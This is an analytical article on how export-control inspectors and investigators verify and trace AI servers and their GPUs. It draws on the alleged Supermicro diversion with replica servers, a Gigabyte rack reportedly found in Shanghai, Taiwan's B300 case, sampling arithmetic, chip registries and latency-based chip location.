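A post-shipment verification is a government visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. An inspector checking AI servers will probably start with the serial numbers on the boxes, since she can read them without opening or turning on anything. If they all match her list, she may report that the goods are there. But BIS controls these servers because of the accelerators inside, which she hasn't yet seen.

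### From a label to an accelerator

Suppose she visits a warehouse that should hold 100 boxed servers with eight GPUs each. To conclude from the labels that the 800 exported GPUs are there, she has to reason in four steps:

1. The labels match the list.
2. So the listed servers are here.
3. So the servers hold their accelerators.
4. So these are the accelerators that the exporter shipped.

To establish the first step, the inspector needs a reliable list of serial numbers and has to read the labels herself. BIS's records usually have no serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company under inspection provide an inventory with serial numbers before the visit, along with a rack map and its receiving logs. But a company that has secretly sold ten servers can leave them off the inventory, and every remaining label will match. The inspector can avoid this problem by getting the serial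 numbers from the server builder. A mismatch can be innocent, for example if a repair shop has replaced a chassis.

The second step works only if each label is on the machine it was made for. The inspector can test this by starting the server and comparing the label with the serial number in the server's memory. Even if they match, she knows only that the server was there on the day of her visit.

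The third step fails if someone has removed the baseboard, because the serial number on the server's label still matches. To detect this, the inspector has to open the server and count the modules, or start it and list the GPUs that respond.

For the last step, the inspector needs an up-to-date parent-child record, which lists the GPUs in each server. Attestation can then confirm that the GPUs in front of her are the ones listed. She has to check their identities as well as their number and model, because a company that bought two shipments of 800 GPUs and diverted one could otherwise use the remaining 800 to pass both inspections.

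Reading labels catches careless diversion. Suppose that out of 100 buyers, 90 are honest, five have sold their servers without trying to hide it, and five have sold theirs and put labelled replicas in their place. An inspector who only reads labels will catch the five careless sellers. The other 95 buyers pass, and 90 of them are honest, so a pass raises the chance that a buyer is honest from 90% to about 95%. Reading the labels again won't raise it further, because the replicas pass every time.

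### The Supermicro case

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that something like this happened to Supermicro. In March 2026, they charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro isn't a defendant and the indictment doesn't name it, but the company has publicly acknowledged its connection to the case.

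Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment refers to B200, H100 and H200 GPUs, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

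New export restrictions were due to take effect on 13 May 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent to a Company-1 executive that January: "We can ship all your 512 x B200 by Feb." Gerut takes 512 to be the number of GPUs, which would fill 64 eight-GPU servers. If it was the number of eight-GPU servers, the order would have contained 4,096 GPUs.

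As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began to audit the customer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest Company-1 had enough data-centre space. For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff.

Supermicro scheduled a stricter audit for August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled Company-1's warehouses with labelled, non-working replicas. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the serial numbers came from the real servers. The Justice Department's summary describes serial-number stickers on the replicas but doesn't say where they came from. If the stickers were genuine, the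 numbers would have matched Supermicro's sales list.

The count at this audit was 2,107 servers, but accounts differ on where the figure came from. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes it to Supermicro's compliance team. According to Gerut, Sun gave the figure in a message telling Liaw that the audit of three warehouses had gone smoothly, while Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Both accounts could be true if the worker later put Sun's figure in a report. In that case, even the first step of the inference would have failed, because nobody independent had compared the labels with the list.

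In December 2025, BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors allege that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for the visit, and that Sun answered the officer's questions while posing as someone from Company-1's law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say in its summary whether the officer was convinced.

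Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes, the only one of these outlets to date the written plea agreement, gives 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

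Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Sun's plea settles his own guilt on the four counts, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the three men deceived the company too. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation into server purchases. The company disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

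### 2,107 labels and 16,856 chips

If each server in the August count was supposed to hold eight GPUs, the 2,107 labels stood for 16,856 GPUs. With H100s or H200s, their combined TPP would be about 267 million, 22 times the 12-million limit BIS later set for renting computing power to restricted customers. With B200s, it would be about 607 million. If the whole count were wrong, the error could affect enough GPUs for several large clusters.

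It isn't clear how many of the 2,107 were replicas. The Justice Department refers to "thousands" of replicas over the whole scheme, while Gerut writes that the defendants allegedly staged hundreds for the August audit. The count probably also left out some of the servers Company-1 had bought. At an assumed price of $400,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers. Some may have arrived after August, and Company-1 may have claimed that others were in data centres, but an auditor with the sales ledger could have asked about the difference.

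An inspector who wants to do more than read labels usually has time to test only a sample. If she picks servers at random from the sales list, her chance of finding at least one problem is

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

where f is the share of servers missing (including any replaced by replicas), d is the chance that her check exposes a missing server when she picks one, and n is the number she checks. Each pick has a chance f × d of exposing a problem, so (1 − f × d)ⁿ is the chance that all n picks fail to expose one.

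Suppose 5% of the servers, about 105 of the 2,107, are missing. The table shows how her chances depend on the quality of the check.

| Chance that the check exposes a missing server (d) | Chance of detection with 60 servers | Servers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |
| 0 | 0% | No sample is large enough |

The bottom row applies to an inspector who reads labels on well-labelled replicas. She could read all 2,107 and still have no chance of finding the problem. A better test can help more than a larger sample. In the third row, checking ten servers with a perfect test gives her a 40% chance of detection, which is higher than her chance from checking 60 with the weak test.

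The third row may also be too optimistic, because the formula treats the checks as independent. Replicas from the same workshop probably look alike, so an inspector who is fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. If her method has a 10% chance of working on all of them and a 90% chance of working on none, checking 60 servers gives her only a 9.5% chance of detection (0.1 × 95%), and checking more could never raise that above 10%.

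Sample size matters even when the test is perfect. If 1% of the servers are missing, testing 60 gives about a 45% chance of detecting at least one missing server. At Company-1's scale, that 1% would be 21 servers, with 168 GPUs.

The Supermicro allegations describe the opposite situation, in which a large share of the servers on display were fake. An inspector who turned on five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one replica if half the servers were fake, and would have found one on the first try if all of them were.

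The formula also holds only if the inspector chooses the servers. If the warehouse manager picks the 60 instead, he can choose only ones that work. The inspector should also draw her sample from the server builder's sales list before she arrives, because a sample of the boxes on display can't include servers the owner has left out.

### What better checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the Supermicro indictment that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them against names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and examine labels and serial-number stickers for tampering. Because it may be possible to forge serial numbers, they also suggest using the numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation, though this takes more time and money. The next table compares how these checks would deal with three kinds of problem.

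| Check | Non-working replica | Real server without its GPUs | Real server with the wrong GPUs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Missed | Missed | Missed | Perhaps a minute per server |
| Examine the label for tampering | Sometimes exposed | Missed | Missed | Trained staff and genuine labels for comparison |
| Start the server and list its GPUs | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the GPUs' serial numbers don't match the build record | Unpacking, power and cooling |
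| Attest the GPUs | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if a record links each GPU's identity to the server | The same, plus verification software |

Inspectors can examine the label closely with little extra effort, but that can't show them what is inside the server. It would also help little if nobody had moved the label, for example if somebody had sold the baseboard from a genuine server.

Starting a server is much more informative than reading its serial number if the inspector then lists the GPUs, because an ordinary server without accelerators will also start. Attestation is more reliable than the software's own list of GPUs because it is harder to fake. A valid attestation reply doesn't show where the GPU is, so the inspector would first have to disconnect the machine from any outside network to make sure that the GPU in front of her produced the reply.

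Both tests will sometimes raise false alarms. Delta's A100 servers were available about 99.4% of the time. If genuine servers were as reliable, an inspector who started 60 of them would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one that didn't work. One failure is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but she could settle the question by opening that server and looking for the modules.

The credentials check is easy, and it might have exposed the false identity that Sun allegedly used in December. But it only verifies people's identities, and a genuine employee of the buyer can also lie, so the inspector still has to test the servers.

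Some of the failures alleged in the Supermicro case could have been prevented at almost no cost. An auditor who stayed at the warehouse and chose a few boxes to open would have had a much better chance of finding the replicas. Shorter notice would also have helped. Gerut reports that Sun expected the August staging to need about 100 people, who would have been hard to assemble overnight.

A case in Taiwan suggests that even a good check won't stop a sale if the people involved want it to go through. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing Digitimes, reports that Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading firm, ordered 130 servers and declared itself the end user. An order for eight or more of these servers triggers a site inspection. In September 2025, inspectors reportedly found a working data centre that didn't have the racks, power or bandwidth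 for 130 B300 servers. That many servers would need about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, even if each drew only the 10.2 kilowatts of NVIDIA's older eight-H100 server.

According to this account, nobody objected. A sales manager at NVIDIA's Taiwan office allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete, and Supermicro approved the sale. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of the servers later went to China. These claims are also unproved, but if they are right, the inspectors had strong evidence without reading any serial numbers. An inspector who depends on the sale should not decide whether it goes ahead.

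A better inspection is easier in a working data centre than in a warehouse. Servers in the data centre already have power and cooling, so an administrator can run the attestation software while the inspector watches. Running six eight-H100 servers together in a warehouse can take about 61 kilowatts, and liquid-cooled machines also need a coolant supply. The inspector could instead have the sampled servers moved to a nearby data centre, as long as someone she trusts travels with them.

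A good test on a modest sample of servers may well take less time than reading every label. At a minute each, reading 2,107 labels takes about 35 hours. If it takes two hours to unpack, start and test a server, and the site can run six at once, testing 60 servers takes 20 hours. These times are assumptions, and a heavy server could easily take longer.

BIS would still struggle to visit many sites. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers that Company-1 bought. Avellar and Grunewald argue that even this sum would leave BIS short of resources, and that the agency's technology is outdated. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly, labour-intensive and invasive. They would reserve them for high-risk exports or for sites where a cheaper remote check has found something odd.

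Private auditors could carry out more of the visits, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. An exporter's own staff have a conflict of interest, as the allegations about the "friendly" auditor illustrate. An accredited auditor might have a milder version of the same conflict if the exporter chose and paid them, so it would be better for BIS to assign the auditors.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspecting the largest shipments. At an illustrative $50,000, a visit to Company-1 would have cost about $3 for each of the 16,856 accelerators. A thousand such visits would cost $50 million, or 11% of the requested budget, and BIS would also have to find and train the inspectors.

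With so few inspectors, BIS might do better to test five servers at each of 12 sites than 60 at one. Five perfect tests have a 23% chance of exposing a buyer who has diverted 5% of its servers, but a 97% chance if it has diverted half. Small samples would catch most large diversions, and BIS could reserve longer visits for sites where a server failed the test or the sales ledger had discrepancies.

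## Tracing a diverted server back to its buyer

An inspector starts with a sales record and checks whether the server is still where the seller sent it. In a backward trace, an investigator starts with a server found where it shouldn't be, or a document describing one, and tries to find out who bought it.

A server's serial number is much better suited to tracing the server back to its buyer than to finding its current location. Later repairs and resales don't change who first bought S-100, so the builder's sales record stays accurate for as long as the builder keeps it. S-100's location can change the day after an inspection. A trace can also be useful when the label is false. An investigator who looks up the number on a replica of S-100 will learn who bought the real one. That company is a good place to start, because whoever copied the number probably had access to the machine or its papers.

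The holder also has less control over a trace than over a forward check, where it can refuse to let inspectors in. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were obstructed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A trace can use documents the holder wrote for someone else. For example, a company that borrows against its servers has to describe them to the lender, which has good reason to want serial numbers.

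A trace can't begin until someone finds a diverted server. If a buyer has 100 servers and one appears abroad, the trace gives an investigator a reason to visit the buyer, but she still needs a forward check to locate the other 99.

### A rack in a loan document

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. The Straits Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which says that one of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month included a serial number. Sending such a rack to China without a US licence is illegal.

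Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and got back the manufacturer, Gigabyte, and a model name that matched its GB300 NVL72. It then asked Gigabyte who had bought the machine and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.

Two days after the story came out, Gigabyte gave a partial public answer. It said the number belonged to a sample unit that it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 after obtaining an export permit, according to *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸 技嘉：相關流程完整且合法合規*, a report on the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News* (聯合新聞網). So Gigabyte had a sales record and could find it within days once it had a reason to look.

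News reports differ on whether the serial numbers belonged to the servers or the chips. In a story The Straits Times carried as *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Reuters wrote that Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers of servers, but also that Bloomberg had identified the chips from "their serial numbers". AsiaOne ran the same story under a headline about chips, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) also says Bloomberg identified the chips by serial number.

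The serial number belonged to the rack. Bloomberg's report describes a single serial number and calls it the rack's, and Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* does the same. Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, also referred to the rack's serial number at a press conference on 30 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海 技嘉：GB300出口符規定*. The warranty search returned a rack's model name, which also supports this.

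The case shows that one server-level number can be enough to find the first buyer without identifying any chips. Nobody has published an identifier for any of the 72 GPUs that the rack should contain, so the trace can't establish that those GPUs are in Shanghai or that all 18 compute trays are still in the rack. If the documents had identified individual chips, NVIDIA could have found its sale to Gigabyte, but it might still have needed Gigabyte to say which customer got them.

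Liu disputes even that the rack is in Shanghai. He argued that the data show only that it reached Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *台厂技嘉喊冤“也是受害者”，大马再陷AI芯片转运疑云*. He has a point, because a loan document records the borrower's claims, and a borrower could list a machine it doesn't have. But an invented number would be very unlikely to match a real Gigabyte rack of the right model, so somebody connected with the loan probably had access to the rack or its papers. The rack most likely went to Shanghai, though only an inspection could confirm it.

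### Where the Gigabyte trace stopped

Public information traces the server only as far as an unnamed company in Malaysia. Gigabyte knows the company's identity and has asked it for an explanation, but a supplier can't search a customer's premises or seize its sales ledger. The customer had agreed in writing not to send the server to a prohibited destination. If it broke that agreement, Gigabyte can stop supplying it and pursue it under the contract. Gigabyte has also begun comparing its internal records with customs documents, according to *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞* (黃, 2026).

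Governments have stronger powers, but neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte by the time of the press conference. Malaysia has admitted that it has no specific law against physically re-exporting the chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Malaysian officials may therefore find it hard to act against the buyer even if they learn its name.

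Other server makers think NVIDIA is best placed to track the machines. They told reporters anonymously that NVIDIA makes the final decision on which customers may buy, and that server makers can't realistically track a rack after the sale (聯合新聞網's *伺服器遭轉賣上海* has the fullest account). They have an obvious interest in shifting this responsibility. But if they are right about the approvals, NVIDIA may already know the Malaysian customer's name, even though it sold the chips to Gigabyte. It still wouldn't know from the approval alone which rack the customer received or what happened to it later.

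It is easy to claim too much when the links between a server and its buyer are missing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's charge that Huang lied when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Her basis was that the chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. The rack can't settle whether he lied, because Gigabyte won't say whether Megaspeed was a customer and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the rack never belonged to Megaspeed, its presence in Shanghai doesn't show that Huang's count was wrong.

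Even this partial trace was possible only because a borrower wrote down a serial number. The second company in Bloomberg's report, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site. Their model names had a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers. Gigabyte may have sold the same models to many customers, so the names don't identify even the first buyer.

### Counting 74 servers by shipment

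Prosecutors in Taiwan worked back from an exporter to the seller. In August 2026, the Keelung prosecutors' office indicted nine people over the 130 B300 servers sold to Flying Tiger Tech, the trading firm that had passed a site inspection. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

Some reports list eight defendants, but 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告* lists nine and mentions a further charge against three men over a distributor's money. Only two of them are among the eight defendants in the resale case, so the third man is probably the ninth defendant. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors say one defendant, the distributor's general manager, has confessed.

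The servers arrived in batches of two, 64 and 64. 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the alleged shipments in detail:

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Indonesia, then China |
| Two dates in February | 24 | Indonesia, then China |
| 11 April (re-export from Japan) | 8 | Japan, Hong Kong, then China |
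| Never exported | 56 | Japan was the declared destination |

The first three rows add up to 66, the number in the first two batches. The last two add up to 64, the number in the third. The figure of 74 thus comes from dated export consignments, whose quantities match the deliveries exactly. A second account, 聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, gives a different date for one of the February shipments but the same quantities. Neither account mentions serial numbers.

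Prosecutors could do without serial numbers because the case involved one order of known size and one man who handled the exports. But Taiwan's export records can show only the first leg of a journey. For 58 of the 74 servers, that leg ended in Indonesia or Japan, so prosecutors must have relied on other evidence that those servers went on to China. The servers allegedly went to two Chinese customers. If one of the servers turned up, a list of the serial numbers in each consignment would show which customer had received it.

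Taiwan's coast guard was investigating drug smuggling when it came across a man who had filed false papers to export AI servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Customs officers had also become suspicious of the last 56 servers and asked for an export permit, and the case became public before the government had issued one. Officials therefore stopped those servers by questioning an export declaration, and didn't need to know which GPUs were inside.

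### Thirty-two GPUs without a buyer

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300 GPUs on internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The visible data included exact model names and unique device identifiers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Because the data came from individual running chips, it is better evidence than a loan document that particular GPUs exist and are in use.

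Lava warned that an internet address doesn't definitively show where a server is, because traffic can pass through one country while the hardware is in another. It also wrote that the finding doesn't establish an export violation. Lava's post doesn't name the network's owner, but The Information identified it as China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. An address on a carrier's network could belong to one of its customers, so it is also uncertain who operates the hardware.

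The device identifiers were probably driver UUIDs. To find a buyer, an investigator would first need a record linking each identifier to a module, which NVIDIA may well have, and then the server builder's records. Neither Lava nor NVIDIA has publicly tied any of the 32 GPUs to a sale.

If the 32 GPUs are in ordinary eight-GPU servers, they would fill four of them. The serial numbers of those four servers would probably lead an investigator to the first buyers faster than the GPUs' UUIDs would.

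### Half of one per cent of what?

NVIDIA responded to the Lava report by addressing diversion as a whole. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", and that approved countries had tens of millions of GPUs in service. The company no longer denies that smuggling happens. Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

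In 2025, US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted NVIDIA chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). By November 2026, they believed the trade in these chips was worth billions of dollars, The Straits Times reported.

These claims use different units, and in the quoted statement NVIDIA doesn't specify the total of which it is taking half of one per cent. If that total is all GPUs in service, and "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, half of one per cent is at least 100,000 GPUs. The table converts the other figures at $50,000 per GPU, the price implied by the earlier assumption of $400,000 for an eight-GPU server.

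| Claim | GPUs |
|---|---|
| US officials' estimate in 2025 | About 25,000 |
| Servers worth $510 million that allegedly reached China in the Supermicro case | About 10,200 |
| A trade worth $2 billion, the low end of "billions" | About 40,000 |
| Half of one per cent of 20 million GPUs | 100,000 |

On this reading, the officials' estimate of 25,000 is only about 0.13% of the GPUs in service. NVIDIA's claim about the share and the officials' estimate could both be right. NVIDIA and the officials would still disagree about whether the number matters, and the share is a poor guide to that. If 100,000 H100s had reached China, their combined TPP would be about 1.6 billion, more than 130 times BIS's 12-million limit.

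The percentage also depends heavily on which GPUs are counted. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of its tens of millions of GPUs need a licence for China. If only five million do, the same 25,000 chips are 0.5% of them.

Court cases cover only the diversion that prosecutors have found and charged. If they catch one diverted chip in ten, a share of 0.5% in court cases means 5% overall, but nobody knows the actual detection rate. Cases also lag behind events. The Gigabyte rack, for example, surfaced about a year after it was shipped, and there was no sign that investigators had asked Gigabyte about it.

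The officials' figures have problems too. The estimate of 25,000 dates from July 2025, before the alleged B300 shipments from Taiwan, so it is probably too low for the end of 2026. A dollar figure can overstate the number of chips if smugglers charge more than the normal price. It can also include servers that a suspect company bought but that may not have reached China. Prosecutors count the two separately in the Supermicro case. The people Bloomberg consulted in 2025, who knew the investigations or the black market, doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 high-end processors.

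The total could be much larger, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is. NVIDIA's figure is weak evidence that diversion is small, because it depends on how much prosecutors have found.

### Adding up servers

Even with a longer list of diverted servers, an investigator couldn't count the chips without knowing how many accelerators each server currently holds. She would also miss any modules sold separately.

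She would then have to avoid counting the same server twice. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis" but with the customs code for computers. At the declared price of $264,108 each, there were about 42 units. Bloomberg judged that price too high for storage chassis but plausible for servers with Hopper chips. The company's loan documents list the 32 H200 servers. Some or all of them may have come in that shipment, but neither record has serial numbers. Adding the 42 and the 32 could count as many as 32 servers twice, or 256 GPUs if each server has eight.

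Court cases are similarly hard to match to chip sightings. The 74 servers in the Keelung case would hold 592 B300s at eight each, and all had allegedly left Taiwan by April 2026. Lava reported its 32 B300s in October. Those chips could be in four of the same servers or have come from somewhere else. Prosecutors counted consignments and Lava counted device identifiers, so only a parent-child record could show whether any of Lava's chips were in the Keelung servers.

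Even a list without duplicates would be a poor basis for an estimate, because the servers on it would not be a random sample. Bloomberg found its rack because a company had borrowed against it, and Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records for the same reason. A company that bought its servers with cash would appear in neither set of documents, and there is no reliable way to estimate the number of such companies from the borrowers.

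## Ways to join chip records to server records

Investigators could match diverted chips to servers far more easily if governments made companies record which server holds each chip. Governments could also try to locate the chips directly, which would require much less information about servers.

### A registry with or without servers

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS could pick chips from it at random for checks and compare what different companies report. If two companies claimed chip C-5, or a company that had never bought C-5 sent it in for repair, BIS would have a reason to ask questions.

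A registry like this doesn't need to list servers. A fuller version would also record the baseboard and server that hold each chip, and owners would update it at every swap. The table follows C-5 through both versions. Company A buys server S-100, later uses C-5 to replace a failed module in another of its servers, S-200, and then sells S-200 to company B.

| Event | Registry of chips and owners | Registry that also lists servers |
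|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA sells baseboard B-20 to an integrator | C-5 belongs to the integrator | The same, and C-5 is on B-20 |
| The integrator installs B-20 in S-100 | No change | B-20 is in S-100 |
| The integrator sells S-100 to A | C-5 belongs to A, if the integrator reports all eight chips | S-100 and everything in it belong to A |
| A moves C-5 to S-200 | No change | C-5 is in S-200, if A reports the move |
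| A sells S-200 to B | C-5 belongs to B, if A reports which chips are in S-200 | S-200 and everything in it belong to B |

The simpler registry still requires sellers to link chips to servers, because companies trade in servers and each seller has to know which chips are inside to report the sale correctly. An integrator or A can look this up, but a distributor with a sealed carton can't unless the carton comes with a parts list. If a server with eight chips goes from an integrator to a distributor, a reseller and then a user, the three sellers have to report 24 chip transfers between them. In the fuller registry, each seller reports only the one serial number on the outside of the box.

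The fuller registry can still be wrong about who owns a chip. If A forgets to report that it moved C-5 from S-100 to S-200, the registry will still show C-5 in S-100 after B buys S-200, so it won't show that B now owns the chip.

Updating a registry at every swap would probably cost little. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, 20 million GPUs would need about 90,000 updates annually. If each update takes ten minutes, that is 15,000 hours of work, or seven or eight full-time jobs across the world's data centres. At Titan's much higher failure rate, it would be about 500 jobs. Getting thousands of resellers to report at all, and checking that they report honestly, would likely cost more.

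BIS could consult either registry without first finding the right integrator. But only the fuller registry records which server a chip is in, and neither helps with a chip whose seller lies or never reports. Avellar and Grunewald would like the registry to include re-exports from third countries, but concede that some foreign governments and re-exporters may not cooperate.

### Locating a chip by its response time

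A chip that is running can help to establish its own location, because a signal takes time to reach it and come back. Avellar and Grunewald set out how this would work:

1. The chip's maker issues a firmware update that lets each chip answer location checks, using a secret key of its own.
2. The maker sets up landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations near the main data-centre hubs.
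3. BIS asks an exporter or end user to start a check with the nearest landmark.
4. The landmark sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures how long this took.

Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), T is the time from challenge to reply and p is the time the chip spends producing its signature. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres even if it signed instantly, which rules out mainland China.

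A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours and networks get congested. A reply from Johor, just across the strait, could take 40 milliseconds in poor network conditions, about as long as one from Shanghai would take in very good conditions. So the method is better at ruling out diversion than at showing it. Uncertainty about signing time also weakens the check. If signing takes 30 milliseconds and that time can't be verified, the limit on distance grows by 4,500 kilometres, which makes the check nearly worthless for this purpose.

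The estimated cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald cite an earlier study by Brass and Aarne, which estimated that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over five million controlled GPUs, the yearly cost would be between 50 cents and $2.50 per GPU. These figures presumably leave out the time BIS would spend investigating chips that reply slowly or not at all.

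Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive. But an operator could interfere with the timing to hide a chip's location, and someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting the chip's private key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. They were thinking of well-resourced states, and a reseller in Southeast Asia would find extracting the key much harder.

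NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group used to argue that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The prototype addresses part of that objection, but nobody has yet published results from a large fleet, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

If the method works, it could make server records unnecessary for many purposes. The chip replies under its own key, whichever server it is in, so the check doesn't depend on an integrator's build record or a technician's repair log. Moving C-5 from S-100 to S-200 would not affect the next check. BIS would still need a list of chips and their expected locations, which the simpler registry could supply. Scher and Thiergart also favour following chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the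 chips and partly because developers can increasingly split one training run between several sites.

Chips in a boxed server can't reply, so the method would miss any diversion during shipping. In the Supermicro case, missing replies would have had an innocent explanation, since genuine servers in a warehouse wouldn't have replied either. BIS could require buyers to connect each chip within, say, 90 days of delivery or show it to an inspector. Without a deadline, a buyer could blame missing replies on a delayed data centre for a long time.

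Server records would still be necessary after a diversion. If police seize a rack that has never been online, they need its serial number and the builder's sales ledger to find the first buyer.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that does some of this. It introduced the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates its general release to May 2026. The operator installs a small program on each server, which collects data about the GPUs and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. The software is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only for the last two, so a Hopper chip such as the H100 or H200 can appear in the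 inventory without cryptographic proof that it is genuine.

The inventory is close to a parent-child record. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, each entry covers one machine and can include its system identifier, the number and type of its GPUs, their UUIDs, a list of serial numbers, a city and country, and the dates when the machine joined and left the service. NVIDIA doesn't specify what the serial numbers belong to, but they are probably the GPUs' numbers, since the sample entry lists two of them next to two GPU UUIDs. If so, the report would link UUIDs to printed labels, which investigators usually can't do. The system identifier may not match the number on the server's label, so someone might still have to link those two.

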